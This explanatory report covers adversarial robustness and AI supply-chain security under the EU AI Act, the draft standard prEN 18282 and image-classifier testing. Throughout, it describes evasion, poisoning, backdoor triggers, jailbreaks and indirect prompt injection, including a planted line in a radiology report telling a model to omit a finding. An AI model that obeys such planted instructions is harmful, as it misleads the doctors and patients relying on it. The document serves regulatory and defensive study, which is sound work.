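# Adversarial robustness standards and supply chain security for AI systems in regulated sectors

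## The attacks, the components and the kinds of standard

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. It concerns a model's worst-case performance on inputs an attacker chooses, whereas an ordinary accuracy test measures average performance. Supply chain security concerns which models, datasets, libraries and services a system's builder took from others, and whether anyone tampered with them on the way. Regulators increasingly ask for both. The two belong together because an attacker who can't fool a finished model may still be able to tamper with one of its components.

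A common reference for much of the vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also known as AI 100-2. It classifies attacks on predictive systems, which assign a label or a number to an input, and generative systems, which produce text or images. It leaves out ordinary break-ins to the computers that run a model, since older cybersecurity taxonomies already cover those.

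### Where an attacker can get in

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that reads a radiologist's report and writes a short summary for the referring doctor. The tool is built in an ordinary way, and very little of it is the company's own work. The company downloaded an open-weight language model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and trained it further on a public dataset of anonymised reports. A free Python library carries text between the hospital's records and the model. A hosted service, another firm's larger model that the tool reaches over the internet, compares each summary with the report and flags discrepancies.

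An attacker can go for the text that the tool reads, for the data that shaped its model, or for the components themselves.

An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model and leaves the model itself unchanged. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In one well-known experiment, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and an image classifier misread the signs. Attackers outside the laboratory tend to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing website detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

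This bears on how a standard defines its terms. In CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard from two of the European standards bodies, an adversarial example is an input with "a small perturbation" compared to a typical one. NIST's glossary requires only a modified input that makes the model misbehave. A tester who took the narrower wording as the whole of the problem would try faint, nearly invisible changes and might never try blurring. (The draft also has a broader term, model evasion, which sets no limit on the size of the change.)

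Language models are vulnerable to two further attacks through their input. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character with no scruples. In prompt injection, instructions placed in the model's input divert it from its intended use. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. NIST gives the example of an email that causes an AI assistant reading it to forward other messages to the attacker. In the hospital tool's case, the injected instruction could be a line in an outside report telling the model to leave out a finding.

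The attacker in a jailbreak is the system's own user. When the instructions arrive inside a document, which both NIST and the European draft call indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. The distinction is less clear when users type the injected instructions themselves, and NIST groups that case with jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks".

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with training data or a pre-trained component to change how the resulting model behaves. In a 2008 demonstration, researchers trained a spam filter on examples of spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. This sort of damage usually shows up in the accuracy figures. A backdoor is harder to notice because the hidden behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first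 published backdoor attack of this kind, in 2017, researchers added a small patch of pixels to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class, which a test on clean pictures would not reveal.

A confidentiality attack extracts information that should stay secret. An attacker might query a model and infer from its outputs that a particular patient's record was in the training data. If the dataset contains only cancer patients, this reveals the patient's diagnosis. CEN-CENELEC uses the term "confidentiality attack". NIST calls this category "privacy compromise" and includes the theft of a model's parameters or architecture in it.

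### Threat models

A system's robustness depends on the attack, so testers use a threat model to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals an attacker may have: putting the system out of action, making it produce wrong output, extracting private information and, for generative systems, misusing the system. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data, to "black-box", where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the answers. Access means what the attacker can use or change, such as the query box, the documents that the model will read, some of the training data, the parameters or the source code of a library. Knowledge and access are separate. For example, anyone can download the open-weight model inside the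 hospital tool, as the company first received it, and study every parameter without being able to alter the copy that the hospital runs. They could also develop an attack on the downloaded model and then try it on the hospital's version, since adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another.

NIST's scheme has no separate heading for the attacker's budget, though the topic comes up throughout. Recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a query limit hinders them only if it is set well below that. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck would find.

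For image classifiers one can write the idea down exactly. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Then f is robust at x if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the budget, the largest change that the attacker may make, and ‖δ‖ is a measure of the change's size. The measure might be the largest alteration to any single pixel or the number of pixels altered. A model that tolerates a faint change to every pixel can fail when a few pixels change completely. Even a mathematical proof of robustness holds only for changes within its ε, under its chosen measure. Randomized smoothing, a technique that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, gives such proofs for changes of limited overall size. A sticker on a road sign may well exceed that size, in which case the proof does not cover it.

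The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters at least as much. In research on evasion, many defences have looked strong against standard attacks and later failed. In one study that NIST cites, researchers got past 13 published defences using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence in place. The results originally reported for those defences may have been accurate, but they measured robustness only against attackers who had not adapted to the defence.

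A vendor who calls the hospital tool "robust" without saying against whom has made no claim that anyone could check. A filter on incoming text, for example, may help against a stranger who can get one misleading document into a patient's file, but it does little against a supplier's employee who can edit the model's parameters. The research literature has the same problem. According to Vassilev and colleagues, results are routinely incomparable because they rest on different assumptions and methods.

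### Checking the components

Some of the hospital tool's four outside components are easier to inspect than others. Engineers can read the source code of the Python library, though it may call on other libraries that nobody at the company chose. They can't read the model in the same way because it is a very large collection of numbers, and organisations may be unable to audit it for planted behaviour as they would audit open-source code. Researchers have shown that backdoors in a pre-trained model can survive further training.

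Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and the files sit on servers that belong to other people. Someone who buys a lapsed domain from such a list can put new content at the old address. The hosted service is the hardest to examine, because the hospital tool's maker never receives a file. The supplier could replace the model overnight, and the contract largely determines whether the maker finds out.

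Two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, help verify components that come as files. A hash is a short value computed from a file. If the downloaded file's hash matches the published one, that proves, for practical purposes, that it is the same file the publisher hashed. A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved exactly that file. Neither proves that the file is safe, because a publisher can unknowingly hash and sign a poisoned dataset.

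The tools are still useful despite that limit. Published hashes defeat the trick with the lapsed domain if the downloader checks them, and an SBOM (software bill of materials), a machine-readable list of components, gives the maker a record of what to check. But hashes show only where a file came from and whether it changed, not how it behaves. For behaviour, NIST advises treating a model as an untrusted part and designing the rest of the system so that a bad output can do limited harm. The hospital tool, for example, doesn't need permission to edit the patient's record.

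### How a requirement comes to bind

A statute is binding whether or not anyone agrees to it, and it usually states the required result in general terms. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Engineers need much more detail than that to test a system.

In the European Union, much of the detail comes from harmonised standards. The European Commission asks one of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, to write a standard in support of a particular law. If the Commission then publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the law unless someone shows otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, it shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities. The same mechanism applies to medical devices,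 so the maker of the hospital tool might encounter it under both the AI Act and medical device law.

The law is mandatory, but following the standard is voluntary. A manufacturer may choose another technical solution, but it must then demonstrate compliance without relying on the standard, which helps explain why most would rather follow it.

Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, the presumption of conformity extends only as far as the standard covers the Act's requirements. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a guidance page from a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, warns that even a standard with a reference in the Official Journal may not cover every necessary aspect. A draft standard does not confer the presumption. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) describes 17 drafts under another EU law, on the security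 of connected products, as candidates for the presumption and "not holders of it". The CEN-CENELEC draft on AI cybersecurity is in the same position.

Other documents carry no such presumption. NIST's taxonomy is voluntary, and its opening pages carry a notice that it has no force of law. Supervisory guidance, in which a regulator explains what it expects of the firms it oversees, usually creates no new legal duty, but a bank that disregards it will have to explain itself to its examiners. Contracts can make any of these texts binding. If a hospital writes NIST's attack categories into its purchase terms and the vendor signs, the vendor must test against those categories, even though the taxonomy is otherwise voluntary.

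### Process and performance

Requirements differ both in how binding they are and in what they demand. A process requirement obliges someone to take an action and record it, while a performance requirement sets a result that the system must reach.

Prompt injection in the hospital tool illustrates the difference between a process requirement and a performance requirement. A process requirement might oblige the vendor to test the tool before each release with documents that contain planted instructions, and to keep the results. A vendor whose tool obeys the planted instructions in 60 out of 100 documents can meet this requirement, as long as it keeps the results. A performance requirement might allow planted instructions to alter the summary in no more than 2 out of 100 documents, when the tester knows the tool's defences and has a week to prepare. These figures are invented, but any performance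 requirement needs an acceptance criterion, which is the result that counts as passing. It also needs a threat model, because otherwise the vendor can pass by choosing a weak attacker.

There are good reasons to require a process rather than a pass mark. Attacks change quickly, and a test result describes only one moment, so a pass mark written into law could be out of date before it applies. The tolerable failure rate also differs between uses, which is why Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk. A duty to test can bring a weakness to someone's attention, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fix it.

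Many requirements mix the two by letting the provider set its own acceptance criterion. The system can then fail against a number, but the provider has chosen that number, so the rule's value depends on whether anyone outside the company reviews the choice.

A standard can also carry full legal weight and still be about process. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, EN 18286:2026 became applicable as a harmonised standard under the AI Act on 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. A provider can run an orderly quality system and still ship a model that is vulnerable to attacks as simple as a sticker.

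The distinction applies to components too. "Keep a list of every model and library" is a process requirement. "Load no model file whose hash differs from the approved one" is a performance requirement, which a machine can enforce each time the system starts. At present, nobody could certify that a model meets the requirement "Use no model that contains a backdoor". NIST cites research showing that, without further assumptions, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

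## The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

Most of the EU AI Act's technical requirements apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, policing or running a power grid, or because it belongs to a product that EU law already regulates for safety, such as a medical device. Responsibility for meeting the requirements rests mainly with the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in five short paragraphs.

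### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The Act doesn't define "appropriate". Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. It sets no deadline and doesn't oblige providers to use the results.

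Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Paragraph 3 does not cover robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. A hospital that buys the report-summarising tool should therefore find this statement in the manual. Neither article expressly requires the provider to include a threat model with it.

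Paragraph 4 uses "robustness" to mean resilience to accidents, whereas the research literature also uses the term for resistance to adversarial attacks. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings. Backup systems are one permitted way to achieve this. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as input and make later outputs worse.

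Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the relevant circumstances and the risks. They must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

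Paragraph 5 sets a performance requirement without an acceptance criterion. It requires systems to be resilient but doesn't specify how many attacks a resilient system may let through or how much effort the attacker may spend. It specifies only one part of a threat model, that the attacker is an unauthorised third party. That description is hard to apply to jailbreaks of language models, because the attacker is the system's own user, whom the hospital has authorised to use it. One could argue that the authorisation doesn't cover getting round the safeguards, but the text doesn't settle this.

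### Suppliers and the largest models

The provider is responsible for the whole system, including the parts that others made. Article 25 therefore requires the provider and any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for the high-risk system to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. For the hospital tool, it could require the firm behind the hosted model to give notice before replacing the model. However, suppliers can still protect their trade secrets, which gives them a ground for refusing to hand over parameters or training data.

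Suppliers who publish their work under a free and open-source licence don't have to sign a written agreement, unless they publish a general-purpose AI model. The volunteers behind the tool's Python library therefore don't need an agreement with the tool's maker. The developer of the open-weight language model needs one if the model is general-purpose, although Article 25 doesn't say whether an ordinary download licence would count. The exception is reasonable, since few people would publish a free library if every medical company that used it could demand a contract. But it doesn't reduce the provider's duty under Article 15, so the provider has to do its own checking where it has no supplier to ask.

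Article 25 also settles who the provider is. A hospital that substantially modified the tool would become its provider and take over these duties.

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which they must document. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025.

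Article 55 is worded more specifically than Article 15, which never uses the words "adversarial testing". But under Article 55 the developer tests for society-wide dangers, so a good result wouldn't show that the hospital tool can withstand a line planted in a radiology report.

In its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presented on 7 July, the Commission commits to strengthening Europe's capacity to evaluate AI models before they reach the EU market. It also plans a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors, including health, finance and energy, can test AI solutions before deploying them. The Commission's summary of the plan gives no pass mark for either kind of test.

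### The postponed dates

The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and a year later to AI in regulated products. Late standards were one of the main reasons for moving those dates. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), the full set of harmonised standards was not expected before late 2026, and several member states had fallen behind in naming the authorities and outside assessors who would apply the rules.

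The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier deadline. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. Systems in service before the new dates must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could therefore release the hospital tool in July 2028, leave its design alone and perhaps never have to meet Article 15. The vendor would also have a reason to avoid a thorough redesign, even one that would remove a known weakness.

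For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act relies on the law of each sector to take up its AI requirements, so Article 15 doesn't bind their makers directly. Medical devices, toys and radio equipment are subject to the Act's high-risk rules on top of their own product law. A group of member states led by Germany wanted to treat all products in this second group the same way as cars, aircraft and trains, but the deal of May 2026 granted only a narrow exception for machinery.

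### The draft standard in its own order

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI standards, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission first asked the two bodies for standards to support the Act in 2023, before the Act was law, and in 2025 it replaced that request with one that covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. A working group of JTC 21 wrote the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, and sent it out for public enquiry in May 2026. (The prefix "prEN" marks a proposed European standard.)

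The contents list, introduction, scope and opening definitions of CEN-CENELEC's draft are free to read. The standards bodies sell the rest, and the German edition costs at least €149.80. The account below of clauses 5 to 12 is based on their headings, which show the topics and their order but not the requirements.

The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. A tampered copy of the hospital tool's open-weight model falls within the draft's scope because the Act names pre-trained components. A compromised Python library in the same system would mostly be a matter for ordinary software security, even if it did more damage.

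Clause 5 sets up a framework, with a subclause called "Required outcomes". In the clauses that follow, the provider works through an analysis. Clause 6 covers circumstances, a term from the Act, and its headings include the system's context, its assets and the conditions of its deployment. Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities, clause 8 threats and clause 9 risks. In the hospital tool, the vulnerability might be that the model can't reliably tell instructions from data. The threat would be a person who plants an instruction in an outside report, and the risk would combine the likelihood of this with the harm done if a doctor never hears of a finding. Clause 9 also has a heading on risk acceptance, which means deciding which risks to tolerate.

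Clause 10 covers measures, clause 11 covers tests and clause 12 covers documentation. Annex A, which gives examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures, is "informative", meaning that it is explanatory and not binding. Annex D, on AI-specific assets such as models and datasets, is "normative", meaning that it is part of the requirements.

### Five kinds of attack and five kinds of measure

Clause 10 takes its structure from the last sentence of Article 15(5). It has a subclause for each of the Act's five classes of attack, and each subclause has the same five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The definitions at the front of the draft describe the five classes more precisely than the Act does.

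| Class | What the draft includes | A possible case in the hospital tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulated training data, and data the model retrieves or uses while running | Altered reports in the public training dataset |
| Model poisoning | Manipulated parameters, architecture, training process or pre-trained components | A tampered copy of the open-weight model |
| Evasion | Inputs that alter the system's correct behaviour | A report worded so that the summary omits a finding |
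| Confidentiality attacks | Extraction of training data, parameters or hidden instructions | Queries that reveal whose reports were in the training data |
| Model flaws | Weaknesses in design, configuration or implementation | A setting that lets text in a report override the tool's instructions |

A model flaw is a weakness, not an attack, and CEN-CENELEC acknowledge in a note to the definition that flaws exist independently of external attacks. The grid includes model flaws because the Act lists them. The definition of data poisoning is also broad. Suppose the tool looked up a patient's earlier reports while writing a summary, and one of those reports contained a planted instruction. This would fit the draft's definitions of both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, so two testers could classify the same attack differently.

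The tampered model can illustrate the five measures, though these examples do not come from clause 10. The vendor could try to prevent the attack by checking the developer's digital signature before loading the file. To detect tampering that got through, it could run each new copy on a fixed set of reports and compare the summaries with earlier ones. It could respond by switching the tool off and resolve the problem by installing a clean copy. The draft defines control as containing the consequences over time, which is narrower than the usual meaning in security, where a "control" is any safeguard. Here it could mean always keeping the full report attached to the summary.

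The grid makes it harder for providers to overlook a whole type of attack or put all their effort into prevention. But it doesn't show that the available techniques are weaker under some of the 25 headings than others. For model poisoning, a provider has far less to write under "detect" than under "prevent", because backdoors are so hard to find. The example above would catch a clumsy manipulation but miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the fixed set.

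Generative AI falls outside the grid and has only a single subclause at the end of clause 10, without the five-part division. The subclause takes up less than a page in the German edition, where its heading is on the same page as the heading of clause 11, while the five classes before it fill about eleven pages. It could still refer back to those longer passages, and the definition of evasion is broad enough to cover many attacks on language models. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its list of terms has no entry for jailbreaks. This treatment looks dated for a standard that would apply from late 2027, and seems to reflect a time when most of the research was about classifiers.

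### Adversarial tests and acceptance criteria

Clause 11 of the draft could turn Article 15(5) into requirements that a system can pass or fail. Its subclause headings include resistance to poisoning, confidentiality, the points in the life cycle that trigger testing, and red-team testing, in which people act as attackers against the whole system. Adversarial testing gets the most detailed treatment, with separate headings for identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and "attacker knowledge assumptions".

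That heading is a good sign, since a standard that made every provider state its assumption would at least make the results possible to interpret. The standard would be more useful if it also required an adaptive attack wherever the provider relies on a defence, but the headings don't show whether it does. None of them mentions the attacker's budget either, though the subclause on test design might cover it.

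The last subclause, "Acceptance criteria", is also less than a page long, which leaves hardly any room for a table of pass marks covering every kind of high-risk system and every class of attack. It might set a general rule for deriving a threshold from the risk, in which case an authority could object that a provider had set its threshold too low. Or it might require providers to choose and record their own thresholds, in which case a provider could pass by recording a lenient one beforehand.

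### Objective criteria and justified alternatives

The draft "provides objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal, according to its scope clause. Principle 3 in the introduction applies to the whole document and lets a provider use alternative measures where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided that it can justify them in the technical documentation.

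These passages are compatible if the criteria apply to results and the exception applies only to techniques. A vendor could then replace one defence with another, but the tool would still have to pass the same test. The passages conflict if the written justification replaces the test. Principle 3 itself doesn't require the alternative to achieve the same result. It also doesn't specify whether a technique is unattainable only when it doesn't exist, or also when it costs too much.

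The draft's reason for being flexible is that the techniques are still evolving and are not equally mature for every type of system. If a standard had prescribed one of the 13 defences against evasion that researchers later broke, companies would have been obliged to install something that didn't work. A rule that required companies to retrain a model or inspect its parameters would also in effect forbid hosted models in high-risk products, because companies like the maker of the hospital tool can't do either. The Act itself is flexible, with its "where appropriate", and a standard written to support it can hardly be much stricter.

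A harmonised standard, however, has legal effect. A company that departs from one normally gives up the presumption of conformity, but Principle 3 allows departures within the standard itself. If the Commission cited the present text without restriction, a provider that had used alternative measures could say that it had followed the standard and claim the presumption. An authority that doubted those measures would have to show that they were inadequate.

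For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so in many cases no outsider would read the justification before the product went on sale. Providers of biometric systems may also assess themselves, but only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards in full, so a generous reading of Principle 3 could let them avoid an outside assessor. Medical device law requires an independent assessment for many devices, so the hospital tool's paperwork would be more likely to get a sceptical review.

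The Commission could still insist on a stricter text. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it wrote that it would assess whether the AI standards offer a "guaranteed level of protection" with regard to the Act's requirements. A level of protection is hard to guarantee if the provider may replace a measure and is the only one to judge the replacement. This objection would largely disappear if Principle 3 also required an alternative to meet the same acceptance criterion against the same attacker. The case for flexibility supports letting providers choose their technique, but not letting them accept a worse result without saying so. Clause 5.3 or clause 11.9 may already contain such a condition, which readers can check by buying the draft.

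### The road to the Official Journal

By the end of November 2026 the Commission had begun to cite standards for the AI Act, but not the draft cybersecurity standard. The first it cited was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC approved in June. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission published the reference through Implementing Decision 2026/2274 and that providers who implement the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* mentions cybersecurity among the subjects EN 18286 addresses, but the presumption doesn't extend to Article 15.

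The German enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282, closed on 15 July 2026. The drafting committee must now work through the comments and prepare a final text, which the Commission must then assess. A standards catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the publication date. That date may slip, since the same entry gives August 2025 as the due date for the enquiry stage, which the draft reached in May 2026. EN 18286 took about four months to go from approval to citation. At that pace, and with no further delay, the cybersecurity standard would carry a presumption of conformity from around May 2027, leaving providers of high-risk uses roughly half a year to adapt before December.

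Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wants public access to the experts' affiliations, the participating consultants' clients and the committees' minutes. Its legal argument relies on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. When the group asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the Commission's department for digital policy said it held no documents showing them.

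In its February reply, the Commission described standard-setting as a private, market-driven and consensus-based activity. The Commission checks that a standard fits the law, but it may not interfere with the technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. Five come from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation, and one comes from the cybersecurity policy unit. The Commission describes the cybersecurity official as less actively involved. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed all existing drafts.

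The European Ombudsman had also asked whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with its own "common specifications", which the Act allows. The inquiry led to a public request on 27 November 2026, in which the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to act on the way the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request doesn't change any draft standard, but it matters for prEN 18282 because a clause such as Principle 3 shifts work and risk between providers and the public, and outsiders can't look up who proposed it or whether anyone in the committee objected.

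The Commission had already proposed a wider reform of European standard-setting in October. It would cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four and let companies use certain interim results to demonstrate conformity before a standard is complete, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile* reports that about 3,650 harmonised standards would become free to read. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to consider the proposal.

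## Testing image recognition in the laboratory and on the road

Image classification has the best-developed tests for an authority that wants to quantify the AI Act's "appropriate level" of robustness. Researchers in that field use the same datasets, attack budgets and standard attack, so they can compare results across models.

### Robust accuracy

Ordinary or "clean" accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy counts an image only if no permitted change to it produces a wrong label. For n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ and a budget ε,

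robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Leaving the image alone is also a permitted change, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Tests on small colour photographs usually limit the attacker to a change of 8/255 in the L∞ measure. A digital image stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker can raise or lower every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the scale, which most people would hardly notice.

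The definition is hard to test because of the word "every". An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, and no tester can try all the combinations. Testers instead search for a harmful change. Finding one proves that the image is not robust, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was too weak. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower it.

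### Projected gradient descent

The basic search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. It relies on the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and on the gradient of that loss, which gives for each value in the image the direction of change that would increase the loss. The tester needs white-box access to compute it. The search then runs as follows:

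1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient and move every value a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label changes or the allotted steps run out, then try again from other starting points.

In symbols, each round computes

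xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))),

where ∇L is the gradient and Π the projection. Suppose one value starts at 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128.

PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

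They also used PGD as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. The developer seeks the parameters θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all permitted changes δ. Their CIFAR-10 model was 46% accurate under the strongest attacks they tried. Nearly all the leading defences since have built on the same idea.

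### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

PGD's results depend on its settings, which are often chosen by the developers of the defence being tested. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two common causes of misleading results. One is the fixed step size, which may be wrong for the model. The other is the usual loss function. If a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD no longer has a direction to follow. They demonstrated this on a published model by dividing all its output scores by a constant, which left its decisions unchanged but allowed PGD to find many more adversarial examples.

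AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeping those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so a defence that disables the gradient is still tested by Square Attack.

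Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. These models came from leading conferences, and some of their developers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for any new defence and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

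RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defences. It also records the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each model. These are some of its CIFAR-10 figures from April 2026, at a budget of 8/255 in L∞:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
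| The same model with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Model of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Small network with a provable bound (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The undefended model gets every image wrong under attack. The top-ranked model does far better, but a faint change still turns a right answer into a wrong one on about 20 images in 100, and its developers needed 300 million additional synthetic images to achieve that. Results are worse on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The top-ranked model for that task on RobustBench reaches 75.22% accuracy on clean images and 42.66% under attack, at the same perturbation limit.

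Robust models also make more mistakes on clean images, and how many more depends on the comparison. The top-ranked model is only 1.1 points less accurate on these images than the undefended model in the table. However, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at 99.50%, which makes the gap 5.8 points. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that even against models of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmarks. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the average loss was 8.5 points at a budget of 4/255. About half of the comparisons across the four benchmarks use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but all the ImageNet comparisons use the same architecture.

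### How weak tests overstate robustness

The MeanSparse row in the table shows why a standard attack isn't enough. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the top model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Testers then used an adaptive attack, which replaced the add-on with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and the figure fell to 73.10%, lower than without the add-on. RobustBench also lists MeanSparse added to another CIFAR-10 model and to a CIFAR-100 model, and both corrected figures are lower than the original models'. Bunzel still names the MeanSparse version as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on the uncorrected 75.28%.

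This kind of error has a long history. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed security against white-box attackers without proof. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", which make the gradient useless to an attacker but do not remove the adversarial examples. The paper presented attacks that overcame each form of gradient obfuscation.

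The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can make gradient-based attacks fail, and so score a high robust accuracy in tests that use them. The defence may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. Or it may pass the image through many rounds of computation, so that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

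Evaluators later drew up a list of five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and it became common to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against this because the five signs don't cover every case. A regulator who put such a checklist into a standard would make the same mistake.

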